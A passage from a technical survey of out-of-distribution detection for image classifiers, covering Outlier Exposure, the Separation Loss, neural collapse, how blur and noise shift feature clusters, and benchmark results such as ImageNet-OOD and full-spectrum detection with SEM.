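The method also worked on text. A classifier of newsgroup posts, trained with Wikipedia sentences as outliers, detected 90% of outliers while wrongly flagging 4.9% of in-distribution texts, down from 42.4%.

How well the network learns to detect OOD inputs depends on which outliers it trains on. When Hendrycks and colleagues used ID images with added noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Images from a generative network helped much less than real photographs. On CIFAR-10, the generated images raised FPR95 from 32.3% to 37.3%, and real photographs then lowered it to 11.8%.

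The variety of the training outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when all its training outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outliers from CIFAR-100, 30 outlier classes worked clearly better than ten, but using more than 50 made little difference. A sample of 50,000 Tiny Images did almost as well as a much larger one.

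### Neural collapse

Outlier Exposure acts on the class probabilities and doesn't specify where the outliers' features should go. Wu and colleagues choose a place for them using neural collapse, an arrangement that Papyan and colleagues observed late in training. In neural collapse, each class's features gather around their mean and line up with the weights for that class.

After complete collapse, the ID features of C classes lie at C points, so they vary in at most C − 1 directions. In a ten-class network with 512-dimensional features, they would vary in at most nine directions. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that complete collapse requires training long after the error reaches zero, but networks show the same tendencies earlier.

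Researchers disagree about whether collapse helps detection. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found that it does, but that it also makes new classes harder to learn from the network's features. They trained a VGG17, a convolutional network, on 100 ImageNet classes and added a small block with fixed weights that encourage collapse. Using a score based on the logits, FPR95 over eight outlier sets was 65.1% with features taken after this block and 87.6% with features taken before it. But when they trained new classifiers on the same features to recognise the outliers' own classes, the error was 66.4% after the block and 41.9% before it.

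In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) reported an experiment in which tighter clusters made detection worse. The experiment tightened them by adding a penalty on the distance between each image's features and its class centre. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose, but the average AUROC fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. The drop is small, and one of the three outlier sets also supplied images for fitting the detector. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) goes further and attributes detectors' failure to notice simple patterns to feature collapse.

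Yang, Kar and colleagues cite a study by Haas and colleagues as evidence that near-collapsed features harm detection, while Harun and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that stronger collapse helps. Both effects are possible, because tight clusters leave more space around the known classes, but this helps detection only if the features of outliers fall in that space.

### The Separation Loss

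The Separation Loss directs outliers there. For an outlier's features z and the class weights w_i, all scaled to unit length, it is the average absolute cosine between them:

L_Sep = (1/C) Σ_i |z · w_i|

The loss is zero when the outlier's features are at right angles to every class weight.

An example with two classes and three features shows the geometry. Let w_1 = (1, 0, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1, 0), so that ID features lie close to the first two axes. Two fully collapsed classes would have opposite weights, but right angles give a better picture of networks with many classes. If the final layer's constants b_k are equal, four possible positions for an outlier compare as follows:

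| Outlier's features | Class probabilities | Separation Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | Favour class 1 | 0.50 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | Favour class 2 | 0.50 |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | Equal | 0.71 |
| (0, 0, 1) | Equal | 0 |

Outlier Exposure treats the last two positions alike because both give equal probabilities, so it can leave outliers in the same plane as the ID features, between the two classes. The Separation Loss moves them to the third axis, which ID features hardly use. The absolute value prevents training from sending outliers to the far side of a class. Without it, the loss in the second row would be −0.5, and the outlier would end up looking more like class 2.

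Wu and colleagues saw this pattern in a CIFAR-10 network. After Outlier Exposure, the features of house numbers, which the network had not seen in training, formed a tighter group farther from two of the in-distribution classes, but lay in almost the same plane. After training with the Separation Loss, the house-number features extended in a new direction.

The full method works in two stages. The developer first trains the classifier with cross-entropy until the classes begin to collapse, then fine-tunes it on a mixture of ID images and outliers to minimise

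L_CE + L_Clu + 0.5 L_OE + L_Sep

The clustering term, L_Clu = −z · w_y, pulls the features z of each in-distribution image towards w_y, the weight vector of its class. For the CIFAR experiments, Wu and colleagues used 300,000 Tiny Images as outliers and fine-tuned for 50 epochs, adding the clustering and separation terms halfway through.

The score for a new image is the sum of its maximum softmax probability (MSP) and its average absolute cosine. This improves only slightly on MSP alone, probably because the cosine term is so small. Even after complete collapse, it is only about 2/C for an in-distribution image, or 0.02 for 100 classes.

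### Results of the Separation Loss

Wu and colleagues tested each term on a WideResNet-40-2, a convolutional network with 128 features. The table gives the average FPR95 over five outlier sets:

| Terms added to cross-entropy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outlier Exposure | 3.36% | 37.77% |
| Outlier Exposure and clustering | 3.62% | 39.91% |
| Outlier Exposure and separation | 2.65% | 33.30% |
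| All three | 2.49% | 29.47% |

Clustering alone made detection worse, which agrees with Ray's result. Clustering helped once the separation term had moved outliers into a separate region. Half of the total improvement on CIFAR-100 came from images of house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 38.7% to 18.0%. On images of textures, it fell by just over one percentage point.

When Wu and colleagues used Euclidean distances instead of cosines to push outliers away from the class weights, the method worked less well. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 43.2%, worse than with Outlier Exposure alone. Giving outliers a separate direction seems to matter more than increasing their distance.

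The gains were smaller on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, FPR95 fell by 2.93 points, from 59.66% with Outlier Exposure to 56.73%. With ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, it fell by only 0.63 points, from 57.51% to 56.88%. DAL, which alters the outliers' features during training to simulate unfamiliar ones, did slightly better on the transformer, at 56.67%. Accuracy did not fall in either network.

### What the Separation Loss requires

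The method needs auxiliary outliers, which a developer in a specialised field may not have. *BootOOD* (2025) generates synthetic ones instead. It also relaxes the requirement of right angles and separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution features by their length.

The network also needs more features than classes. Otherwise, the class weights can span the whole feature space and leave no direction free. Wu and colleagues tested a narrower network, with 64 features for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. FPR95 still fell, but only from 46.4% to 44.3%. The same limit may explain the weak result on the transformer, since ViT-B-16 has 768 features for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, while ResNet-50 has 2,048.

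The third requirement, which need not be met strictly, is that the classes have begun to collapse, so that ID features leave some directions unused. When Wu and colleagues skipped the initial cross-entropy stage and continued from a half-trained CIFAR-10 network, FPR95 barely changed, at 2.53%, but accuracy fell from 95.5% to 94.4%.

When some classes have far fewer images than others, the weights of the rare classes crowd together, so collapse takes a different form. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, the method lowered the average FPR95 only from 18.9% to 17.7%, and on textures it raised FPR95 from 18.1% to 24.1%.

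### Outliers unlike those used in training

Some evidence suggests that training a network on outliers also helps it detect kinds of outliers it was not trained on. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with ordinary photographs as outliers, and it became better at detecting emojis. Wu and colleagues found that the features of unseen test outliers were almost exactly at right angles to the weight vector of their predicted class. The outliers were not quite as separate from the ID features themselves. Their average cosine with the class means was 0.31, down from 0.81 in the ordinary network.

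The CIFAR results probably overstate how well both methods work. The images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which also supplies the training outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from the outliers, but those that remain still resemble CIFAR in source and resolution. This resemblance helps most when one CIFAR dataset serves as OOD data for the other. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, Wu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 25.1% for Outlier Exposure and 24.6% for their own method, compared with 55.8% for CIDER, which uses no outliers.

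*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) uses points on a plane to show the danger of training on unrepresentative outliers. A classifier trained to separate normal points from outliers learned a good boundary when the outliers were representative, but when they came mostly from one side, outliers in other regions could be classified as normal. A method that learned a compact region around the normal points worked in both cases.

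Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, compared more than 30 methods on harder kinds of outlier. For Aircraft and Cars, the outliers were models withheld from training. For Waterbirds, which has two classes, land birds and water birds, they kept the familiar backgrounds but showed neither class. The CIFAR columns use ordinary far-OOD images. The table gives FPR95 for five of the methods:

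| Method | Aircraft | Cars | Waterbirds | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 63.8% | 58.2% | 60.4% | 57.5% | 29.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.4% | 51.5% | 84.1% | 53.0% | 24.3% |
| CIDER | 89.0% | 89.0% | 49.3% | 61.7% | 20.2% |
| Outlier Exposure | 56.8% | 60.3% | 33.3% | 46.8% | 19.5% |
| ASCOOD | 47.9% | 40.8% | 11.4% | 29.9% | 7.7% |

Outlier Exposure helped on Waterbirds even though its training outliers were photographs of cars, but it did slightly worse than MSP on the Cars test. It lowered the AUROC from 82.5% to 70.2% on a similar test with celebrity faces. CIDER did far worse than MSP on both aircraft and cars. Spreading the known aircraft and car models apart evidently did not separate them from very similar new ones.

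The best method in the table, Regmi's ASCOOD, makes its outliers from the training images. It computes how each pixel affects the logit of the correct class, then changes the pixels strongly in the direction that raises that logit. This destroys the object but leaves much of the background intact. The damaged image is a difficult outlier because the network would tend to remain confident about it when the logit rises. The network then learns to give every class the same probability for such images. Changing the pixels in the opposite direction was much worse on Cars, with an FPR95 of 60.2% instead of 40.8%. Outliers made from ID images can therefore be useful, even though simple noise failed in the earlier experiments.

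A developer who trains a network with auxiliary outliers should test it on outliers from both the same source and other sources. If FPR95 is low only on outliers from the training source, the network has probably learned traits of that source.

### A comparison of four training objectives

Many papers that propose a new loss compare it with their own version of ordinary training, which may be weak. Genç and colleagues compared cross-entropy with three common alternatives in the same network, a ResNet-18, using OpenOOD's datasets and no training outliers. The alternatives were:

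- Prototype loss also trains a classifier, but computes the probabilities from distances to one learned point per class. A small extra penalty keeps images close to their own point.
- Triplet loss compares an image with one image of the same class and one of another. With squared distances d_same and d_other, the loss is max(0, d_same − d_other + 1). If these distances are 1 and 1.5, the loss is 0.5.
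- Average precision (AP) loss ranks all images by their score for a class and penalises images of other classes that rank above its members. If the ranking for "dog" is dog, cat, dog, the two dogs have precisions of 1/1 and 2/3, which average 0.83, so the loss is 0.17.

They trained each combination five times. Each cell gives the average accuracy, near-OOD AUROC and far-OOD AUROC, in that order and in per cent:

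| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 200 ImageNet classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 95.0 / 88.2 / 91.0 | 77.1 / 80.9 / 80.5 | 86.7 / 83.5 / 91.2 |
| Prototype | 95.1 / 87.9 / 91.3 | 78.2 / 80.0 / 79.9 | 86.1 / 80.8 / 89.7 |
| AP | 94.9 / 88.8 / 92.3 | 77.2 / 79.3 / 77.7 | 86.7 / 82.5 / 90.5 |
| Triplet | 93.6 / 88.9 / 92.3 | 69.0 / 77.0 / 80.5 | 68.1 / 74.4 / 84.7 |

Triplet loss was competitive at detection on CIFAR-10 but reduced accuracy by more than one point. The reduction grew to 8 points on CIFAR-100 and more than 18 on ImageNet, where triplet loss was also the worst at detection. Genç and colleagues suggest that informative triplets are harder to form when there are many varied classes.

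AP loss improved far-OOD detection on CIFAR-10 by more than one point without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but it did worse than cross-entropy on the larger datasets. Prototype loss had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100 but detected outliers slightly less well than cross-entropy. Cross-entropy was the most consistent overall.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the score also varied with the objective. Triplet loss used the distance to the nearest training image, while the others used MSP or entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the classes. Genç and colleagues also chose the training settings by accuracy on ID images, tested only one type of network and did not report FPR95. They did not include SupCon, CIDER or Outlier Exposure, so the comparison does not show that cross-entropy is better than those methods.

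### When retraining is worth more than a better score

Changing the score takes less compute than retraining the network and leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, so it is worth trying first. It is sometimes enough. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues got an AUROC of 90.6% with the KNN distance on an ordinary ResNet-18. None of the four training objectives that Genç and colleagues tested on this benchmark exceeded 88.9%.

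Results on ImageNet are similar. Sun and colleagues applied the KNN distance to an existing classifier and reached an FPR95 of 54.7%. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with outliers and the Separation Loss and reached 56.7%. Both groups tested on outliers from the same four collections. The training setups and samples may differ, but the extra training brought no clear advantage over a good score.

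On CIFAR-100, retraining the network worked much better than changing the score. The best score that Wu and colleagues tried on their ordinary network had an FPR95 of 62.8%, compared with 37.8% after Outlier Exposure and 29.5% with the Separation Loss. In these experiments, the training outliers suited the task and the network had a few more features than classes.

These results suggest testing the existing network before retraining it. The developer withholds some classes, then tries MSP, KNN and the Mahalanobis distance, with and without scaling the features to unit length. If one of these methods separates the withheld classes well enough, retraining is unnecessary. If they all fail, the features probably lack the information needed to separate those classes, and the developer can try a general pretrained backbone or retrain.

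If the developer has varied outliers that resemble those expected in use, Outlier Exposure is the natural first choice because it takes only a short fine-tuning run. The Separation Loss is worth adding if the network has clearly more features than classes. Without outliers, the developer can try a contrastive loss or make outliers from the training images, but CIDER's results on aircraft and cars show that such training can also do harm. In either case, the developer must check the retrained network's accuracy again, then refit the clusters and set the threshold again because all the features have changed.

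## What corruptions do to feature clusters

A classifier can recognise a blurred dog and still give it features far from those of other dogs. Blur alters simple statistics in the network's first layers, and the later layers pass the change on. This can cause a false alarm on an image that anyone would recognise. A corruption can also move an unfamiliar image into a known cluster.

### From pixels to channel statistics

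Many filters in a network's first layer respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. The simplest one subtracts a pixel from the one beside it:

r = x_right − x_left

Noise adds an independent random number to each pixel, so neighbouring pixels differ more. If the noise has variance s², the variance of r rises by 2s². Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so they differ less. Similarly, *Robust Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, 2026) describes blur as removing high-frequency content (fine detail) and most kinds of noise as adding it.

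Many convolutional classifiers, including the ResNets, then apply batch normalisation to each channel:

y = γ (r − μ) / σ + β

During training, μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images, and γ and β are constants that the network learns. After training, the network uses fixed values of μ and σ accumulated from the training images, so these values describe clean images if the training images were clean. If r has mean m and standard deviation t for a corrupted image, the layer's output has mean β + γ(m − μ)/σ and standard deviation |γ|t/σ, instead of the intended values of about β and |γ|.

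Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that r has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on clean images. Let γ = 1 and β = 0. If r follows a normal distribution, its average after a ReLU is then 0.4 times the normalised standard deviation:

| Change to the image | Standard deviation of r | After normalisation | Average after ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
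| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.73 | 0.69 |
| Blur that averages each pixel with the one beside it | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Half the contrast | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Every pixel brighter by 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The blur row assumes that neighbouring differences are uncorrelated. The noise averages zero, but it raises the channel's average by 73% because ReLU keeps the positive fluctuations and discards the negative ones. Extra brightness cancels out in this filter but would raise the mean of a channel that responds to bright areas. One group of remedies recomputes μ and σ from the corrupted images, which would undo the change at this layer.

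### From early layers to the final features

The next layer computes weighted sums of these channels. If the average of channel c changes by Δ_c and a filter's weights on that channel sum to w_c, the average of the filter's sum changes by Σ_c w_c Δ_c. Some of these changes may cancel, but training on clean images doesn't specifically push the weights toward cancellation.

The final average pooling does not remove the error either. In ResNet-18, averaging over 49 positions shrinks independent fluctuations by a factor of seven but does not reduce a shift shared by all positions. The features of images with the same corruption also tend to shift in similar directions, so they can end up close together.

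Mondal and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise, using standard deviations from 25 to 255 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. As the noise increased, the network's activations became less stable and more concentrated at small values. This fits the earlier finding by Xie and colleagues that corruptions bring the clusters closer together.

Vision transformers usually use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation from each image instead of relying on stored values that may not fit a corrupted one. It can correct a change in the overall size of the features but not in their relative pattern, so a corruption can still move an image away from its class's cluster.

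### How small changes add up to a false alarm

A corruption can move an image far from its cluster without changing any single feature much. Suppose a detector measures the squared Mahalanobis distance from the dog cluster over 512 independent, normally distributed features, with a 95% cut-off of about 566. If blur moves every feature of a dog by half a standard deviation, the average squared distance rises from 512 to 640. Suppose also that foxes differ from dogs in only 20 features, by two standard deviations in each. Their average squared distance is 592, so the blurred dogs are on average farther from the dog cluster than the foxes are.

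Sharp dogs have an average squared distance of 512. The blur adds 512 × 0.5² = 128 to this average, while the foxes' differences add 20 × 2² = 80. The detector therefore flags about 97% of the blurred dogs but 76% of the sharp foxes. If blurred dogs count as ID and sharp foxes as OOD, the AUROC is about 19%.

Real features are correlated and not exactly normally distributed, so these percentages are only illustrative. A real corruption could also increase the Mahalanobis distance more than in this example, because a small shift adds a lot to the distance in directions where the features of clean images vary little.

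### How a shifted input can land inside a cluster

The same distance can also miss a corrupted input. In the earlier example with two features, the detector flagged the point (0, 2) because its squared distance from the dog centroid at (0, 0) was 16, above the cut-off of 5.99. Suppose this point is a sharp image of a fox, and blur removes half the detail that distinguishes it from a dog, moving its features to (0, 1). The squared distance drops to 4, and the detector accepts the fox as a dog.

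Corruption can also move a known image's features into the wrong cluster. If noise shifts a dog image's features from (0, 0) to (6, 0), they match the cat centroid exactly. The classifier then labels the image "cat", and the detector does not flag it.

Wang found signs that corrupted images of new classes move into known ones. Wang studied generalised category discovery, in which a model sorts unlabelled images into known and new classes but has labels only for the known ones. In one experiment with 80 known and 20 new CIFAR-100 classes, Wang added severe Gaussian noise to a quarter of the unlabelled images. SimGCD, an existing method for this task, put only 2.6% of the noisy known-class images and 8.2% of the noisy new-class images in the right class.

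Wang then added noisy copies of the labelled images to the training data. Accuracy on noisy known-class images rose to 61.0%, but accuracy on noisy new-class images fell to zero. Wang suggests that noisy images of new classes were being grouped with the known classes. This can't be confirmed from accuracy alone, but a developer who trains on noisy images of a known class, such as dogs, to prevent false alarms should check whether the detector now also accepts noisy images of new classes, such as foxes.

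### ImageNet-OOD

In 2023, Yang and colleagues measured how corruptions and other changes in appearance interfere with the detection of new classes. Their dataset, ImageNet-OOD, contains 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. They took the images from ImageNet-21K so that the new classes would come from the same source as the known ones.

Most of the work was removing ambiguous classes. The team excluded every class that was a broader or narrower version of a known one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also excluded all living things, because everyday categories such as "herbivore" overlap with known animals in ways that ImageNet's hierarchy does not record. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people could tell apart from the known ones by sight, which ruled out pairs such as violin and viola. Finally, they spent six hours reviewing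 the images and removing those with likely labelling errors.

They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Besides MSP, KNN and the Mahalanobis distance, the detectors were:

- Max-Logit, the highest logit
- Energy, the logarithm of Σ_k exp(z_k)
- Max-Cosine, the highest cosine similarity between the features and any class's weights
- ViM, which combines the logits with how far the features lie outside the main directions of ID variation
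- ReAct, which clips large activations before scoring
- ASH-B, which removes small activations before scoring

The table gives the average AUROC when known classes count as ID and clean ImageNet-OOD images count as OOD. Only the appearance of the known classes varies between columns. "Artworks" refers to ImageNet-R, which includes cartoons, sculptures and toys.

| Detector | Clean photographs | Corrupted photographs | Artworks | Sketches |
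| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Max-Logit | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 80.7% | 55.4% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
| ASH-B | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| ReAct | 63.4% | 41.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% |
| KNN | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

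An AUROC below 50% means the detector usually ranks the two groups in the wrong order. KNN scored the corrupted image of a known class as more abnormal than the clean image of a new class in 60.3% of pairs. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on corrupted photographs from 39.7% to 60.3%, but lower it on clean photographs from 59.3% to 40.7%.

KNN's low AUROC was only partly due to corruption, since KNN was already the weakest detector on clean photographs. Its AUROC fell by 19.6 percentage points, less than MSP's drop of 24.3. MSP and ViM make a better comparison because both started at 79.8%. Corruption lowered MSP to 55.5% and ViM to 46.4%, so ViM was clearly more sensitive to appearance.

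Yang and colleagues also counted false alarms among images that the classifier got right. They set each threshold to reject 75% of the new-class images and measured the share of correctly classified images that the detector also rejected:

| Detector | Clean photographs | Corrupted photographs | Artworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
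| KNN | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

A system using the KNN detector would withhold more than nine in ten correct answers on corrupted photographs, and even one using MSP would withhold more than half.

A milder change can also make an image seem less normal to a detector. When the team zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a ResNet-50 still recognised it with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, MSP, Energy, ViM and ReAct all rated the photograph as more normal than at least 99% of the new-class images. Afterwards, that share fell to 95.3% for MSP, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct.

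The artworks might be easier to flag because they differ more from ImageNet overall. To check this, the team compared groups of artworks and new-class images at similar distances from their closest ImageNet images, as measured by a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the artworks more easily, while the evidence for MSP was inconclusive. The distances depend on how the separate network weighs style against content, so the comparison does not settle which shift is larger.

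These results apply to convolutional networks and the detector versions available in 2023. The tests did not include vision transformers or Mahalanobis++, which came later.

### What untrained networks reveal

Yang and colleagues also tried seven detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has not learned any classes, so it should not be able to tell known classes from new ones. As expected, the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD was close to 50%.

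The detectors nevertheless reacted to appearance. With blur and noise at the highest severity, they tended to flag blurred images as OOD and to rate noisy images as more normal than clean ones. They also tended to accept the artworks as in-distribution. Results were similar with two other convolutional architectures, except for ViM on one of them.

The simple filter described earlier may explain this for scores based on logits. Noise strengthens a filter's responses, while blur weakens them. Unless training changes this, stronger responses lead to larger differences between the logits, which MSP measures as higher confidence.

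The test shows that a detector can separate blurred images from sharp ones without recognizing their content, so a high AUROC on blurred images is not evidence that a network has learned useful classes. The near-50% result for ImageNet-OOD also supports the claim that its images look much like ImageNet's, at least in the simple statistics that a random network picks up.

Yang and colleagues go further and argue that a sound detector should score 50% on every dataset when the network is untrained, because the network has not learned anything about ID data. This argument is less convincing for a distance-based detector, which is fitted to the features of ImageNet images and so has a reference group even if the network's weights are random. Blurred images do differ from that group.

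Training can also reverse how a network responds to noise. In the trained ResNet-50 that Mondal and colleagues examined, noise concentrated the activations at small values, which makes low confidence more likely. Results from an untrained network therefore show that the scores are sensitive to appearance, but not which corruptions a trained network will flag.

### Noisy images as one another's neighbours

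Large general backbones often separate new classes well, but noise can still dominate their features. Wang examined this in a frozen DINO network, before any training on this task. DINO is a vision transformer trained without labels, and a predecessor of DINOv2 and DINOv3. The images again came from the 20 new classes of CIFAR-100, and about a quarter of them had Gaussian noise at severity 5.

The nearest neighbour of every noisy image was another noisy image. If noise had no influence on the features, only about 25% of these neighbours would be noisy, since a quarter of the images were. Noise therefore affected which image was closest more than class did. DINO is a transformer, so the fixed statistics of batch normalisation cannot explain this result.

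The paper presents the figure alongside t-SNE plots and does not state whether Wang computed it from the plots or from the full features. It states that two related measurements used the full features. One of them concerns SimGCD, which fine-tunes DINO's last block. After fine-tuning, only 8% of the noisy images had a nearest clean image from the same class. Guessing among the 20 equal-sized classes would give 5%.

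Nearest neighbours do not measure how far the noisy images lie from the clean ones, so the 100% figure alone does not show that a detector would flag them. The figure also comes from one severe corruption and a single run. Even so, it is a reason for developers to check the quality of unlabelled images before fitting clusters to them, since some clusters may represent noise instead of content.

In Wang's other experiments, corrupting a quarter of the unlabelled images lowered SimGCD's overall accuracy by 14.5 to 37.6 percentage points across five datasets. On every dataset, accuracy on the new classes fell by more than it would have if the model had misclassified every corrupted image but done as well as before on the clean ones. The corrupted images had therefore also damaged the clusters that the clean images depended on.

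### Differences between corruptions

An average over many corruptions can hide large differences. Kozyra and Reinert report separate results for 19 types of corruption in CIFAR-10-C, using a ResNet-18. Here the corrupted images count as OOD, so a detector meant only for new classes should have an AUROC near 50%. The table shows nine of the 19 types:

| Corruption | MSP | KNN | Mahalanobis | ODIN |
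| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixelation | 54.1% | 53.8% | 52.1% | 50.9% |
| JPEG compression | 55.1% | 54.0% | 51.7% | 51.3% |
| Brightness | 53.2% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| Fog | 62.2% | 61.1% | 53.5% | 68.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 61.7% | 61.9% | 60.2% | 64.6% |
| Contrast | 69.5% | 66.5% | 58.4% | 80.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.9% | 60.7% | 59.5% | 43.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 63.4% | 64.6% | 63.3% | 44.0% |
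| Impulse noise | 70.2% | 72.6% | 72.3% | 47.8% |

KNN barely reacted to pixelation but detected impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, with an AUROC of 72.6%. ODIN reacted strongly to contrast changes but rated images with shot noise as more normal than clean ones. Like the untrained networks, ODIN flagged blur and accepted noise, though the cause may differ. A developer who tested ODIN on only contrast or only noise could therefore misjudge how well it detects corruptions in general.

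Accuracy also depended on the type of corruption in Wang's experiments on CIFAR-100. SimGCD correctly classified 21.0% of the known-class images with zoom blur, but no more than 2.6% with any of the eight other types, which included noise, fog and snow.

Kozyra and Reinert also compared their score, TASTE, with a simpler version that ignores the classifier and uses only the size of the gradient of the training data's log-density. On CIFAR-10-C, the simpler version did slightly better, with an average AUROC of 63.6% against 61.9% for the full score. On ordinary OOD datasets, such as house numbers and scenes, it reached only 44.5%, while the full score reached 76.5%. So a score can be among the better ones at detecting corruptions but worse than guessing at detecting new content.

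### The case for flagging corruptions

Mondal and colleagues, however, want these alarms because corruptions can make a network's answers unreliable. They published their framework in 2025 and extended it in 2026 with tests of 21 detectors on changes in appearance. They had tuned the detectors on images with new content, so none had an advantage from seeing the test corruptions beforehand.

The table compares two tasks for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the first, corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C count as OOD. In the second, the OOD images show new classes and come from OpenOOD's near-OOD test. Gram, the last detector in the table, compares products of channel responses, which largely describe texture.

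| Detector | AUROC for corrupted photographs | AUROC for near-OOD classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 78.5% | 76.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.1% | 55.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| ViM | 84.9% | 72.1% |
| KNN | 85.0% | 71.1% |
| Gram | 88.0% | 61.7% |

All six detectors found corruptions more easily than new classes. KNN looks like a good detector in the first column, but its sensitivity to corruptions was a disadvantage in the tests with ImageNet-OOD. Gram was the best of all 21 detectors at detecting corruptions but one of the weakest at detecting new classes.

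Mondal and colleagues propose a detector that transforms each penultimate-layer feature with a function made of three straight segments, then computes the energy score. Its AUROC was 84.7% on the corrupted photographs. Averaged over eight kinds of shift, its AUROC was 71.2%, second to 71.7% for a version of MSP with rescaled logits.

These detectors are unreliable on some kinds of shift, even for a developer who wants to flag any change. One of the eight test sets contains pictures of ImageNet classes made by BigGAN, an image generator. The AUROC on this set was 37.9% for KNN and 32.9% for the Mahalanobis distance, so both tended to rate the generated pictures as more normal than real photographs.

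These tests report AUROC for separating clean images from corrupted ones. If corruptions matter because they cause errors, the tests should instead measure how well a detector separates correct predictions from wrong ones.

Yang and colleagues combined corrupted photographs of known classes with clean images of new classes, and counted only correctly classified images as ID. MSP had an AUROC of 80.8%, compared with 57.1% for the Mahalanobis distance and 51.9% for KNN. KNN reacted to corruptions but was hardly better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. On this evidence, the argument from errors supports MSP more than it supports distances between features.

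Kozyra and Reinert show on handwritten digits that the TASTE score can distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Moving a digit within a larger frame left both the classifier's accuracy and the average TASTE score unchanged. Rotating the digit lowered the accuracy and raised the score. Scores based only on the likelihood of the image did not distinguish the two cases.

The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10 photographs, where TASTE had an AUROC of 63% for images moved sideways or vertically and 68% for rotated ones. Kozyra and Reinert do not report the classifier's accuracy on these two groups, so it is unclear how many alarms would have been justified.

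## Telling a change of image quality from a change of content

A detector trained on images of dogs but not foxes may give a blurred dog and a sharp fox the same score. The operator then can't tell from an alarm whether to clean the lens or expect a new kind of animal. A detector meant to find new classes should flag only the fox.

### Full-spectrum detection

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) proposed testing detectors on this distinction. In this test, clean and altered images of known classes both count as ID, and only images of new classes count as OOD. With the four-way test set, this means comparing all the dogs, sharp and blurred, with the foxes.

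A full-spectrum AUROC depends on how many of the known-class images are corrupted. Since AUROC is an average over pairs, a corrupted share c gives

AUROC = (1 − c) × AUROC_clean + c × AUROC_corrupted

In the ImageNet-OOD tests, MSP had an AUROC of 79.8% with clean photographs of known classes and 55.5% with corrupted ones. A test with equal numbers of both would give about 68%, and one with 10% corrupted photographs about 77%. Because the combined figure depends on the mix, the two results are worth reporting separately.

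### How SEM subtracts appearance

Yang, Zhou and Liu also proposed a detector for this setting, called SEM. It treats the final features as a mixture of content and style, and the statistics of the first layer as style alone. Subtracting one from the other should then leave the content:

1. For each channel of the network's first layer, compute the mean and standard deviation over all positions in the image. Together these numbers form the style description x_n.
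2. Fit a Gaussian mixture with three clusters to the style descriptions of the training images. Fit a second mixture, with one cluster per class, to their final features x.
3. Score a new image by the difference between its two log-likelihoods:

   SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

The formula comes from assuming that content x_s and style x_n are independent, so that p(x) = p(x_s) p(x_n). Dividing by p(x_n) then leaves p(x_s), the probability of the content. Some invented numbers show the intended effect:

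| Image | log p(x) | log p(x_n) | SEM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp dog | −20 | −10 | −10 |
| Blurred dog | −50 | −40 | −10 |
| Sharp fox | −50 | −10 | −40 |

The final features alone give the blurred dog and the sharp fox the same score. After the subtraction, the blurred dog looks as normal as the sharp dog.

The full method also fine-tunes the network. It blends pairs of training images to imitate a change of style, then trains the network so that the first-layer statistics of real images lie close together and away from those of the blends.

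### Are style and content independent?

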